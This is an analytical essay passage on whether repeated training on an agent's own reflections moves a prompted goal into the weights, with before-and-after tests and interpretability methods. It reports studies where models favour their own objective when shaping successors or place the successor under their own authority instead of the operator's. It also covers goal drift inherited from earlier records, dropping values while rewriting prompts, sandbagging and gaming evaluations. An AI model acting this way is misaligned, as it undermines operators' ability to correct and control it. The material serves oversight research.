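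The shop's diary probably has the same bias. An agent whose goal is to close many tickets will write about the ones it closed, and seldom about the refund it rightly left for a human. Training on such notes may carry the bias into the weights, but this is an inference, because Zhao and colleagues did not train on any. The Absolute-Zero result is at least consistent with it, because that model also practised only completing tasks.

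These experiments all measured whether models lost a safeguard, not whether they acquired a stated goal. A model that refuses less after writing a lot of code has not acquired the aim of writing malware. The findings are therefore more relevant to the shop's second instruction, to ask a human about refunds above 50 euros, than to its first, to resolve tickets. If weekly training weakens the habit of asking, the model is less restricted in how it resolves tickets, even if its goal of resolving them has become no stronger.

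### Why repeated internalization breaks down

Researchers have also tried to train useful lessons into a model's weights round after round. Here the first problem is that the model gets worse at its job. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents*, studied models with 4 and 8 billion parameters that answer research questions by searching the web. Each round has four steps:

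1. The current model works on a set of questions.
2. A language model summarizes the records of that work as lessons.
3. The current model, with the lessons in its context, acts as the teacher.
4. A copy learns to imitate the teacher without seeing the lessons, and becomes the current model for the next round.

On-policy distillation, the method Ye and colleagues used to train prompts into weights, improved the models in the first round. In later rounds their performance collapsed, in some cases falling below the original model's. Chen and colleagues found three causes.

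First, some lessons were too specific. When lessons recorded details of individual tasks, 74.4% contained a particular web address or domain, and 93.9% contained names or phrases tied to one question. These lessons helped for a round, then did harm once the questions changed. General principles, such as how to plan a search, stayed useful for longer.

The teacher also received lessons at the wrong time. When all of them were in its context from the start, it already had advice about finishing a task when it should have been starting to search. By the third round, models trained this way answered without searching at all in 63.82% of cases. This never happened when a selector gave the teacher only the lessons relevant to its current step.

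The third cause was on-policy training, in which the student acts and the teacher corrects it. If the student has gone far off course, the teacher can only improve the next move in a bad sequence. After one update, the student averaged 21.9 turns per question, compared with 2.5 for the original model and 4.5 for the teacher. Training on the teacher's complete, successful examples was more stable. Combined with general principles and step-by-step selection, it preserved the gains over successive rounds.

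Differences in setup may explain why this result seems to conflict with earlier ones that favoured on-policy methods. Ye and colleagues measured only one transfer, so they could not have seen a collapse that begins in the second round. Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model on three tasks in turn, and it kept its earlier skills, but their teacher had an expert's answer for every question. Chen and colleagues' teacher had only lessons drawn from the model's own work, and each weakened student became the next teacher.

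These tests measured skill at web research, but the causes suggest what might happen to an instruction. "Resolve as many tickets as possible" is short, general and relevant to almost every conversation, so it is more like the lessons that lasted than a rule about 50 euros is. The instruction is also in the agent's context throughout the conversation, even when the agent should be finding out what is wrong. The agent might close tickets without investigating, much as some models answered without searching.

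Repeated training can also affect how a model uses new text. After several rounds with all the lessons present from the start, the models performed worse even when given fresh lessons in their context. If the same happened with instructions, a new goal from the operator might have less effect in month three than it would have had in month one. The successful recipe avoids this problem, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a more stable method can also reinforce undesirable behaviour. Because the recipe trains only on attempts that succeeded, a poor definition of success would enter the weights more reliably.

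None of these studies gives a model one goal in its prompt, trains it on its own output for several rounds, and tests it after each round with the goal removed. Experiments on prompt distillation and character training start with a known text but transfer it into the weights only once, while Absolute-Zero goes through many steps without a prompted goal to track. Chen and colleagues come closest to the shop's loop, but they track skills rather than goals. Any claim about whether a stated goal would grow, fade or change over eight weekly rounds is therefore an extrapolation.

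### When an agent reflects on its goals

An agent might also change its goal by thinking about it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* discusses "value systematization", Richard Ngo's term for when an agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. Utilitarians are his main human example. They start with much the same moral intuitions as other people but end up caring mainly about maximizing welfare, which covers many of those intuitions and overrides others.

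Conflict between goals is one likely trigger. The shop's agent has to resolve many tickets and also wait for a human before large refunds, and on a busy afternoon it can't do both well. It might write in its diary that both rules exist to settle problems at the lowest total cost. That goal is simpler than the two instructions and broader than either, whereas selection on ticket counts would narrow the original goal. It also turns the 50-euro limit into a rule of thumb, which the agent could drop whenever waiting seemed to cost more than the refund.

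The essay lists other triggers. Developers may deliberately encourage reflection, as Anthropic does in its constitution for Claude, where it says it hopes Claude will examine its values and endorse them. An agent may meet situations that nobody's stated preferences cover, or revise its beliefs about the world in a way that makes an old value hard to apply. If the shop's agent writes its conclusions in the diary and the shop trains the next version on them, that version can start from the broader rule without repeating the argument for it.

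The opposing view is that an agent benefits from reflecting on its strategy but not on its goals. On this view, an agent can work out how to clear a queue without asking whether the queue is worth clearing, and developers can aim for agents that do not question their instructions. The essay replies that planning probably sometimes involves asking whether a subgoal is worth pursuing, so even an agent built purely for capability is likely to habitually question goals. It concedes that it is less obvious that this habit would extend to the agent's highest goals.

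The shop's agent can reason a thousand times a day about whether to send a second follow-up message without ever reasoning about why tickets should be resolved. The argument from conflict is stronger, because clashing instructions force the agent to choose between them, and an agent that faces the same choice every day has a practical reason to write down a general rule. But that rule might be only a modest strategy that leaves both instructions intact, such as passing refund requests to a human early in the day.

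### What models keep when they rewrite their own prompts

*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) provides limited evidence on repeated self-training. Stroganov gave six models tools to write, test and replace their own system prompts, with no change to their weights. Each run began with an empty prompt. Every model worked under three different instructions in separate runs: one set no aim, one told the model to make itself happier, and one told it to make itself better by whatever standard it chose. Across 54 runs, honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared as values in most of each model's runs.

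One run looks much like systematization. Claude Sonnet 4.5, working on its own happiness, reduced its prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." It removed the instructions for putting its values into practice because, it reasoned, values produce behaviour and such instructions are overhead. The same reasoning would justify deleting an instruction such as a 50-euro limit.

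Claude Opus 4.5 also kept its prompts short, but Grok-4 kept adding values to its list when told to improve itself. GPT-5.1 wrote itself more and more permissions to be content, in one case reaching 2,813 words, and Gemini-3 Pro replaced one named persona with another. In 22 of the 54 runs, a later prompt no longer included wording for at least one of four core values (honesty, helpfulness, safety and acknowledging uncertainty). So stated values can disappear during rewriting, and simplification is only one way this happens.

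The assigned aim clearly affected what stayed in the prompts. Averaged over the models, 99% of the prompts written for improvement mentioned the user, compared with 31% of those written for happiness. The models also judged their own changes poorly. GPT-4o rewrote its prompt 101 times in one run. Stroganov compared answers from before and after 20 of these rewrites, and a blind judge had no reliable preference for either version in any of them. None of the 631 notes and explanations from the improvement runs mentioned that a difference between two test answers might be due to chance. A system that let an agent select its own weekly updates would rely on this kind of judgement.

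Stroganov measured the wording of the prompts, but GPT-4o's case shows that wording can change constantly while behaviour stays the same. The models also had no operator's goal to preserve and no conflicting instructions to reconcile. The study therefore supports the claim that models sometimes compress their stated values when free to do so, but it provides little evidence about agents that have been given a task.

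### A model that identifies with its objective

A goal may be more likely to survive many rounds of self-training if the agent wants later versions to share it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* cites Alex Mallen's argument that values concerned with long-term influence are especially likely to spread because they give an agent a reason to shape its successors.

In a related experiment in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) fine-tuned five models on 1,200 short dialogues about what the word "I" refers to. One set of dialogues taught the models that they were their objective, whatever it was, and that any system pursuing the same objective was also them. Other sets identified the model with its weights, its running process, its model family or its preferences. Hao and Ho removed any statement of a preference, intention or value judgement,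 so the dialogues never taught the models that their objective was worth protecting.

In one scenario, the model prepares training data for a more capable successor. The data contains six equal groups of examples, each teaching a different self-conception, and the model can keep the groups equal or raise one to half of the total. Models that identified with their objective raised the group teaching their own self-conception in 77% of responses, raised another group in 17%, and kept the groups equal in 6%. When they raised a group, they chose their own about 82% of the time, whereas a random choice would pick it about one time in six.

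In a second scenario, the models decided whom the successor should follow. The original models chose the operator in 96% of responses. Models that identified with their objective chose the operator in 46%, made the successor their own continuation in 44%, and placed it under their own authority in 10%.

Hao and Ho tested whether these models were preserving their objective or only spreading a belief about what they were. The models chose separately whether a successor kept their objective and whether it learned to identify with the objective it had. In 98% of responses, they kept their objective, usually with the identity training as well. They almost never chose a successor that learned to identify with a different objective. The original models showed a similar pattern when asked about their preferences, so the fine-tuning may have strengthened an existing tendency.

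However, models that identified with their objective refused a maintainer's proposal to replace it only 8 percentage points more often than the original models did, the smallest such effect among the five self-conceptions. A model can apparently favour its objective when designing a successor and still accept a new objective for itself in most cases where it would have accepted one before.

The researchers installed the identity on purpose, using small adapters and a single random seed. The choices were hypothetical, with fixed options and no tools, and the question indicated that the models were shaping a successor. The shop's agent may have no information that its diary is used for training, but a prompt can supply it. In Maiya and colleagues' character training, one prompt requested a diary entry that the model's future versions would recall. An operator who adds a similar line to the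 nightly reflection prompt, perhaps to make the entries more useful, would tell the agent that it can influence its successor and give it a place to do so.

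## Testing how far a goal has moved

The shop's operator can directly test what eight weeks of training did to their own agent, which they can't work out from published experiments. They run the versions from before and after training on the same tickets, with the same prompts, and compare what the two do. This requires a saved copy of the earlier weights.

### Four tests, before and after training

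In each trial the agent handles one ticket, and the operator records whether it pursued the goal. The useful tickets are those where an agent with the goal would act differently from an agent without it, such as doubtful tickets that it could either close or ask about. Some trials should also include the software that reopens unconfirmed tickets, because otherwise the test measures only a habit of closing them. The operator then runs the trials under four conditions, in this order:

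1. Remove the prompt. The operator deletes the sentence about resolving tickets and leaves the rest of the system prompt in place. A second run without any system prompt is worth adding, since Nief and colleagues found a preference that appeared with one system prompt and vanished without it.
2. Put the prompt back. This shows whether the sentence still changes anything.
3. Replace it with a contrary goal, such as "take as long as you need, and close a ticket only when the customer confirms the solution". The new goal must clearly conflict with the old one.
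4. Try unrelated tasks, such as summarizing a meeting, with no goal about tickets in the prompt. An agent that cuts these short as well may have learned something broader than the instruction.

The test should put the contrary goal in the system prompt, where the operator would normally put it. *Inherited Goal Drift* put one goal in the system prompt and the opposite goal in a user message. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt every time, while the Gemini models and standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly followed the user. A test that put the contrary goal in a user message would therefore partly measure whether the model obeys the operator or the user.

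Every trial needs a new conversation, an empty memory and a fresh test ticket. The tools should be copies that can't send real refunds.

### A worked case

Suppose the shop runs 200 trials in each condition and gets these (invented) results:

| Condition | Pursuit before training | Pursuit after training |
|---|---|---|
| Goal removed | 10% | 70% |
| Goal in the prompt | 90% | 90% |
| Contrary goal in the prompt | 5% | 35% |
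| Unrelated tasks, no goal | 4% | 12% |

Two simple measures summarize the table. Both are this text's own, not established metrics:

migrated share = (70 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 75%

entrenchment = 35 − 5 = 30 percentage points

The migrated share is the rise in unprompted pursuit of the goal divided by the effect the prompt had before training. Entrenchment, as measured here, covers only resistance to instructions, so resistance to later training needs a separate test.

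All of these numbers are subject to sampling error. The standard error of a rate p over n independent trials is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a rate of 70% over 200 trials, this is 3.2 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 64% to 76%. The migrated share combines the errors of three rates, and its interval is roughly 66% to 84%. The interval for entrenchment is about 23 to 37 points, and the interval for the 8-point rise on unrelated tasks is about 3 to 13 points.

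The migrated share is nearly meaningless if the prompt had little effect, because the denominator is then close to zero. It can also exceed 100%. For the smallest Llama model in Ye and colleagues' medical test, it is (76.3 − 59.4) / (66.4 − 59.4), or 241%, because training raised the model's accuracy by more than the prompt had. The 75% is also an average. The agent might pursue the goal on every late parcel and never on a complaint, so the operator should also look at each type of ticket separately.

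A high score under the contrary goal can also occur because training made the agent worse at following instructions in general, including the contrary goal. The operator can check this by adding an instruction unrelated to tickets, such as a limit on reply length, and seeing whether the agent follows it as well as it did before training.

### When the prompt comes back

The second test checks whether a model does worse when it reads the prompt again, which it shouldn't if it has absorbed the prompt. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Context Returns* that models often do worse. They trained models with on-policy context distillation, which trains a student without the prompt to match a teacher with it, and then gave the students the original context again. The context was a system prompt, advice on playing a game, or general guidance for solving maths problems.

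They call a model context-invariant if its output stays the same whether or not the context is present. In symbols, q(y | x) ≈ q(y | x, c), where x is the question, c the context and y the answer. They also define harm as the share of correct answers that the context turns into wrong ones:

Harm = P( wrong with the context | correct without it )

In 8 of 14 combinations of model and task, restoring the context lowered accuracy considerably. In the other six, it either made little difference or still helped. Where it helped, the model seems not to have fully absorbed the context. The table shows four of the 14 combinations, with and without the remedy that Wang and colleagues propose.

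| Model and task | Accuracy without context | Accuracy with context | Harm | With context, after remedy | Harm, after remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical questions | 74.8% | 65.3% | 15.7% | 75.3% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, Frozen Lake | 63.8% | 52.6% | 41.2% | 65.4% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, maths | 61.7% | 61.6% | 15.9% | 62.0% | 14.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B taught by Qwen3-4B, Frozen Lake | 73.4% | 86.5% | 5.6% | 70.1% | 13.3% |

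The medical prompt in the first row raised the model's accuracy from 60.0% to 73.2% before training, but lowered it by 9.5 points afterwards. An operator should compare individual trials as well as averages. In the maths row, the two accuracies are almost identical, yet restoring the context made about one in six correct answers wrong and a similar number of wrong answers right.

Some of this harm is probably due to chance. In the games and the maths problems, the models chose their words partly at random, so they would sometimes have failed on a second attempt even without the context. Wang and colleagues don't report how often this would happen. In the medical test, the models always chose the most probable word, so this randomness doesn't affect the 15.7% there.

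The cause, according to Wang and colleagues, is that the usual training loss only ever looks at the student without the context. Nothing in the training controls what the student does with it. Their remedy, No-Context Anchoring, adds a second term:

L = L_distillation + β · KL( q(y | x) ‖ q(y | x, c) )

The program treats the first distribution in the new term as fixed, so the term only pulls the model's behaviour with the context towards its existing behaviour without it. In most experiments β was 0.5. The remedy reduced harm in 12 of the 14 combinations, and the average reduction across all 14 was 7.2 percentage points. It backfired in the last row of the table, where the context had still been useful and the remedy trained the model to use it less. All the results come from a single training run per combination.

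The same KL divergence limits how much the prompt can still change the model's behavior. For any yes-or-no outcome, such as closing a ticket, restoring the prompt changes the average probability by at most √(KL/2). If the divergence over whole replies is 0.02, the prompt can shift the rate of closing by at most 10 percentage points. But small differences at each word add up over a long reply, and at a divergence of 2 the limit is 100 points, which is uninformative because no shift could be larger.

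If the shop's agent closes 90% of doubtful tickets both with and without the instruction, the goal is context-invariant and has fully migrated by the measure above. The operator can then delete the instruction without changing how often the agent closes these tickets. Wang and colleagues treat this as the aim, which is reasonable for someone who wants to save the cost of a long prompt. But an operator who expects to change the goal in month three needs the prompt to keep its influence.

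However, equal scores with and without the prompt after training don't establish that the goal has moved into the weights, because the prompt may never have had an effect. Before any training, Qwen3-8B scored 71.2% on the medical questions without its prompt and 71.4% with it. The operator therefore needs measurements from before training as well. An agent that ignores its old instruction may also still follow a new one. Wang and colleagues did not try contrary prompts, so the third test is needed to check this.

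### Behaviour that survives a shorter prompt

In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to finish computer tasks without using more authority than each task required, for example without editing a file when reading it would do. The training prompt described the environment and reminded the model to use as little authority as possible. After training, they removed the prompt in stages, testing the model on 206 tasks, eight times each, with three versions of the prompt. They counted a trial as a "safe success" if the model completed the task with sufficient evidence and never exceeded the authority it needed.

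| Prompt | Safe success, untrained model | Safe success, trained model | Trained model completed the task but exceeded its authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 61.65% | 97.63% | 0.73% |
| Without the wording on authority | 60.92% | 97.63% | 0.97% |
| One line | 57.95% | 97.39% | 1.46% |

The trained model barely needed the prompt on these tasks. The doubled rate in the last column is more worrying, although it rose only from 12 trials in 1,648 to 24. It is hard to tell why the untrained model declined, because the one-line version also left out useful instructions about the interface.

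Tu and Tu conclude that the model internalized the behaviour. That seems right for these tasks, but the table is weak evidence that the *prompt* moved into the weights. Removing the wording on authority lowered the untrained model's score by only 0.73 percentage points, so the wording had little effect that training could have moved into the weights. The behaviour more likely came from the reward, which penalized excess authority directly. Tu and Tu also chose this model because it did best of three training runs. The other two had safe success rates of about 86%.

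On an unfamiliar test called ToolPrivBench, the trained model showed almost none of its learned caution without a prompt about authority. It chose an unnecessarily powerful tool in 45.0% of cases, compared with 45.2% for the untrained model. With such a prompt, the rates were 37.9% for the trained model and 41.2% for the untrained one. Training had apparently made the model more responsive to the instruction in a new setting without making it act on the goal unprompted. The shop should therefore run its unrelated tasks both with and without the ticket instruction, because running them only without it could miss a disposition that a few words in a future prompt would bring out.

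Tests on unrelated tasks can also reveal damage that has nothing to do with the goal. Wang and colleagues trained a Llama model on the medical prompt and found that it became substantially worse at recognizing hateful text, with or without the prompt.

### Why each trial needs a fresh context

The goal-reversal test in *Inherited Goal Drift* showed that a record of earlier work can keep a model pursuing an old goal with no change to its weights. An operator who left that record in place could mistake the result for a goal entrenched in the weights. In the test, models managed a simulated stock portfolio for 15 steps to maximize profit, and then the researchers changed the goal to minimizing emissions. The standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept to the old goal, while the version that reasons before acting mostly switched.

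The record can also come from another model. When models took over after 30 steps in which the weaker GPT-4o-mini had drifted from its goal, several that had never drifted on their own continued its drift. A similar test in a simulated emergency room produced much less of this drift, so the effect depends on the task.

Clearing the text may not be enough either. In another version of the stock experiment, the agents were supposed to switch from cutting emissions to making a profit. Many recognized the new goal and put new money into profitable stocks, but failed to sell the environmental stocks they already held, so their portfolios still reflected the old goal. A queue of half-finished tickets could preserve an old goal in the same way, so the shop should reset the test tickets along with the memory.

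To measure how much the old reflections contribute, the operator can also run the agent from before the training with all sixty in its context and the instruction removed. If it closes 50% of doubtful tickets, compared with 10% when its memory is empty, the reflections alone raise the rate by 40 points, and deleting them would reverse that rise.

### Separating a change from noise

Two tests of the same model rarely give exactly the same result, so a difference between weeks one and eight might not mean the model has changed. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) adapts a routine used with laboratory scales. Before trusting a scale, people check that it gives consistent readings and that it measures known weights correctly.

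The instrument is a set of questions about a model's dispositions, such as whether it would accept more access than its task requires. There are 30 questions on this subject, each in six wordings, and another language model labels the answers. Kaplan tested it on two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, after deliberately changing their dispositions by training each on 6,000 medical questions and answers. A known share of these, the "dose", gave subtly harmful advice.

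Several features of the design control for noise:

- Every version of a model answers every question twice. The true difference between the two sets is zero, so the measured difference shows how large chance effects are. Here it was typically about 3 percentage points.
- The main comparison is with a copy that trained on correct advice only, because training of any kind can change a model. With its reasoning off, Qwen refused 31 percentage points fewer harmful requests after training on *correct* medical advice.
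- The statistics treat each question, not each wording, as one independent observation.
- When Kaplan finds no change, he reports how large a change could still have escaped detection.

The smallest change that the instrument detects 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors, which is the sum of 1.96 (for a 5% risk of a false alarm) and 0.84 (for the 80% detection rate). This was about 3 percentage points for a model that gave the desired answer 95% of the time, and 6.5 to 11 points for more variable models. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions. A better judge would hardly help, because the judge accounted for only 2% to 16% of the noise, and most of the rest came from the models' own randomness.

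By the same rule, 200 independent trials before and after training let the shop reliably detect a rise under the contrary goal from 5% to about 13%, but not a much smaller one. If the 200 trials are really 33 tickets in six wordings each, the rise would have to be larger to be detected as reliably. Kaplan found that the similarity between wordings could triple the variance of a comparison, which would widen the interval for the migrated share from 66–84% to about 60–90%.

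The shop can also copy the matched comparison by training a second agent on the same number of reflections, similar in length but written without the ticket instruction. If that agent closes 30% of doubtful tickets without being told to, then 20 of the 60 points attributed to migration in the worked case come from training on reflections in general. The migrated share falls to (70 − 30) / (90 − 10), or 50%.

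Kaplan's most striking result concerns Qwen's ability to reason step by step before answering, which operators can switch off to save time. The table shows the change in how often Qwen declined resources it didn't need, compared with the copy trained on correct advice.

| Share of harmful advice | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
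| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

A model trained on data that was three-quarters harmful advice looked no different from the comparison copy with reasoning on, but shifted by 30 points with reasoning off. Internal activations also shifted steadily as the share of harmful advice rose. In a separate run, 256 tokens of reasoning, usually cut off before the model had finished, hid about four-fifths of the change.

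It isn't clear why. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning first. Reasoning may also let the original safety training take effect. In either case, a shop that tests its agent with reasoning on and later switches it off to save money would be running the agent in a mode it never tested.

Kaplan also put 100 harmful medical exchanges in the unmodified Qwen's context, as if Qwen had written them. They did not shift its answers to the questions about dispositions. Of 240 new medical questions, it left 46 unanswered and gave no harmful answers to the rest. This seems to conflict with *Inherited Goal Drift*. Qwen's reasoning was on, which may explain the difference, since models that reasoned were generally more resistant in the stock experiment. Kaplan reports no such test with reasoning off, so the shop should still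 clear its notes before each trial.

The study covers harmful advice in two small models, not a goal stated in a prompt. Two judges gave its questions an average of 6 out of 7 for how easy they were to recognize as a test, though the more obvious questions showed no more or less drift than the others. A model that deliberately hid a disposition could still defeat the method. The shop's best protection is to use real tickets with the names changed.

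### How often to test

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says an evaluation of a continually learning model has a half-life, because each update makes the old result describe the current model less accurately. It suggests retesting the model automatically whenever it moves more than a set distance from its tested state, and stating in each report how long the result should remain valid. It acknowledges that nobody has fully worked out how to do this.

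In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues propose two substitutes for testing after every update, which they consider ideal but infeasible when a system adapts often and separately for each user. Before release, developers would run copies of the system through many possible histories in a sandbox, to map the behaviours it can reach. After release, monitors would use what a particular copy has experienced so far to forecast how its behaviour will change. The shop could run the sandbox test by training several copies on eight weeks of simulated reflections, including some unusually busy weeks, and giving each copy the four tests. Forecasting is more speculative. The system's actions affect what it experiences next, and Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that this may make some trajectories fundamentally hard to predict.

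The shop has one agent and one update a week, so it can meet the ideal of testing after every update. With Cursor's five-hour cycle, that would have meant more than 30 tests a week. As a compromise, *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) suggests repeating only the parts of an evaluation whose assumptions a change affects, and testing more when the stakes are higher or the change is harder to inspect. Weight updates are among the hardest changes to inspect. A sensible minimum for the shop would be to run the first and third tests every week, and all four before anyone changes the goal.

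Testing only after known updates can miss changes. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), a study of an agent in commercial use, found that the agent's performance also changed between recorded releases. The shop should therefore test on a fixed schedule, even in weeks when it skips the training.

The operator should compare each version with the original model as well as with last week's. If unprompted pursuit rises by 3 percentage points a week, no single week's change will stand out from the noise with 200 trials, but the total after eight weeks is 24 points. Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of one, the chance of at least one in eight weeks is about 34%, so the operator should repeat the test on new tickets before acting on a surprising result.

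Frequent tests can also change what they measure. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that if a model learns from its evaluations, it may learn to pass them instead of becoming safer. This could happen by accident at the shop. If the agent handles test tickets during the day and writes its nightly reflection while they are still in memory, the next weekly training session will include the test.

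## Reading a goal from the weights

Anyone can read the shop's instruction in a few seconds, but the weekly training produces only numbers. An adapter of width 8 on seven 4,096-by-4,096 grids in each of 32 layers contains about 15 million numbers. Behavioural tests can show that the agent closes tickets without being told to, but only if the operator thinks to test for it. Since 2025, researchers have developed ways to use a model's training data or weights to describe what it learned, in some cases without a specific suspicion to start from.

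### With the training data

The operator can ask which instruction would best explain the text the agent trained on. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, by Nathan Hu, Sanmi Koyejo and Christopher Potts, turns this question into a search. The weights stay fixed while the system prompt s varies, and the program measures how well the model predicts the training data with each prompt:

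L(s) = average over (x, y) of [ −log p(y | x, s) ]

If a prompt s* produced the replies, the expected loss has two parts:

L(s) = entropy of the replies + KL( p(· | x, s*) ‖ p(· | x, s) )

The entropy is the same for every candidate prompt. The divergence is zero for the original prompt and, under mild assumptions, for no other. With the earlier probabilities for the shop's doubtful tickets, the loss is 0.500 with the instruction and 0.835 without it. The difference is the KL divergence of about 0.33 from the first section.

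Nobody can try every possible text, so their method, SALVE, approximates the search in three steps:

1. It puts 128 vectors in place of the system prompt and adjusts them until the model predicts the training data as well as possible. The vectors don't have to correspond to any words.
2. With the vectors in place, it asks the model to repeat its system prompt. The model often answers with sentences that describe the vectors' effect, but sometimes with a generic line about being a helpful assistant.
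3. It therefore builds the text one sentence at a time. In each round it samples 16 continuations for each of four drafts, measures their loss on 256 training examples, and keeps the best four.

Hu and colleagues tested SALVE on number lists from teachers whose prompts told them to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls. The recovered text named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. An earlier method that also asked the model to verbalize its vectors succeeded in 7 of 20. Several other methods never succeeded, including one in which GPT-5.4-mini proposed prompts from examples. SALVE had no list of animals to choose from, but it had access to the starting model, and a single prompt had shaped all the data in each run.

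When the researchers diluted the lists with unrelated numbers, SALVE generally named the animal as long as the data still changed a student's preference. It was less reliable when the teacher's preference came from a steering vector instead of a prompt. In about a third of those runs, the search found a text that named the animal but selected a blander one that fitted the data better. The recovered prompts can also contain nonsense. One prompt, recovered from preference data selected to make models sycophantic, contained a promise to give only compliments, followed by text about carbohydrates.

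SALVE also recovered the animal from data that had hardly changed the student's preference. It therefore shows what a model could learn from the data, but not whether a given model has learned it. That can depend on small details of training. When the researchers added 16 meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt, previously resistant models acquired the preference.

The shop's operator already knows which sentence to worry about, so they may not need a full search. They could measure the original model's loss on the logs with and without the ticket instruction, and compare the drop in loss with the effect of an irrelevant sentence of the same length. A search is more useful for finding goals that nobody thought to check for.

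### Comparing activations before and after training

An operator who kept the old weights can run both versions of the agent on the same text and compare their activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this with text unrelated to the training. They gave 10,000 passages to a model before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference at each of the first five tokens j:

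δⱼ = average over passages of [ h_after,ⱼ − h_before,ⱼ ]

Here h is the activation at the model's middle layer. The researchers inserted δ into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word and recorded which words became probable. For a student model that had picked up a preference for cats from number lists, these included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". They also added δ to the model's activations while it answered unrelated questions. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, a model trained on risky financial advice produced a pitch for high-growth stocks.

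Minder and colleagues gave these results to GPT-5, which could also ask both versions of the model five questions. GPT-5 identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of 33 models. Without the activation results, it did so for only 39%, even with 50 questions. GPT-5 had no hints about the subject, but the standard for success was low. For a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes, naming cake baking was enough. A grade of at least 4 out of 5 required more specific details, and GPT-5 reached it for only 30% of the models.

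The trace seems to be a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns the same subject, the model can reduce its loss by representing that subject all the time. This also makes the trace easy to lose. When the researchers mixed the training documents with an equal number of unrelated ones, GPT-5's average grade no longer exceeded 2 in any setting. One of the three models also learned the false facts less well, but the other two were less affected, so a model can apparently keep much of what it learned while the trace fades. Broad training that turns a base model into a chat assistant left little or no readable trace.

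### Training a model to describe its changes

Another approach is to train a model to put its own weight changes into words. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, created 4,760 small weight changes, each of which made a model bring up a particular topic, such as the NBA, after a secret three-digit code. They then trained a describing adapter A on 4,660 of these changes, using the loss

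L(A) = average over i of [ −log p(yᵢ | q; M + Δᵢ + A) ]

M is the starting model, Δᵢ is one of the weight changes, q is the question "What topic were you trained on?", and yᵢ is the correct topic. The same adapter has to work with thousands of different weight changes, so it can't succeed by memorizing one answer.

On the 100 changes that the researchers had held back, Qwen3-4B's answers scored 4.76 out of 5 with the topic adapter and 1.21 without it. The adapter worked even though the question didn't include the secret code. A second adapter, trained on changes from news stories, scored 4.22 at summarizing new stories. But the topic adapter scored only 1.25 on news, and the news adapter scored only 1.22 on topics, so Goel and colleagues had to know in advance what kind of change they were looking for. They also trained a version to report the secret codes, and it got none of 100 right in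 any of five models.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) reduced the first of these limitations by using a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, and hundreds of altered copies with more varied behaviours. They also added a training stage that taught the adapter to prefer accurate reports to invented ones. The resulting adapter could describe some kinds of behaviour it had not been trained on. For example, when a model had learned to answer harmful requests in code, the adapter often reported that the model answered harmful requests, but didn't mention the code.

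False alarms are still common. The adapter reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of responses from models that had learned it, but also in 15.8% from comparable models that hadn't. A single report therefore only about doubles the odds that the model really underperforms on purpose. Building the altered copies is also expensive, but the shop could then apply the same adapter to every weekly version of its agent.

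### Reading an adapter directly

The "weight lens" of Amjith and colleagues needs neither the training data nor a collection of altered models. It takes an adapter and the original model, and ranks a list of candidate words by how strongly the adapter's changes align with each one. To find a word's direction τ_w, the program averages the original model's activations for short phrases that end in the word, subtracts the average for the other candidates, and scales the result to length 1. The word's score is

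s(w) = Σₘ ‖ τ_wᵀ ΔWₘ ‖²

where ΔWₘ is the adapter's change to one of the grids that write to the residual stream. Take a toy model whose activations have only two numbers, and a change with the rows (0.3, 0.4) and (0, 0.1). If "close" points along the first number and "ask" along the second, "close" scores 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25 and "ask" scores 0.1² = 0.01.

Amjith and colleagues tested the lens on 30 students that had learned a preference for an animal or a colour from number lists. Out of 12,688 English words, the lens ranked the right one first for 24 students and in the top ten for all 30. For the cat students, it ranked "kitten" first. The lens always ranks some word first, even for a student with no trait, so the researchers measured ten such students as a baseline. With that baseline, the scores separated the two groups almost perfectly.

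Results were worse for students whose teachers *hated* something. The hated animal or colour never reached the top ten, which instead contained negative words such as "coward" and "stressful". When the researchers added phrases to the candidates and scored all the layers, the right phrase, such as "hate owl", came first for 11 of 19 students. The operator therefore has to put "close tickets" on the list to have a good chance of finding it. Squaring removes the sign, so "close" would still score 0.25 if every number in the toy change had the opposite sign. A high score could therefore come from an agent that had learned *not* to close tickets.

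### With conversation only

An outsider who can't see the data or the weights can still ask the agent what it is trying to do. A specific answer is worth following up, but a denial is weak evidence. Shenoy and colleagues found that Qwen3 models described their implanted behaviours less than 10% of the time when asked, whether they had 0.6 or 14 billion parameters. With a describing adapter, the rate was 37.7% for the smallest model and 77.3% for the largest. Even adding one constant vector at a single layer more than doubled a model's overall rate. This suggests that much of the information was already in the models but ordinary questions didn't bring it out.

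An agent's confession can also be misleading, even with the ticket instruction removed from the prompt, because training on sixty diary entries about fast closures may have taught the agent to talk about speed more than to act on it.

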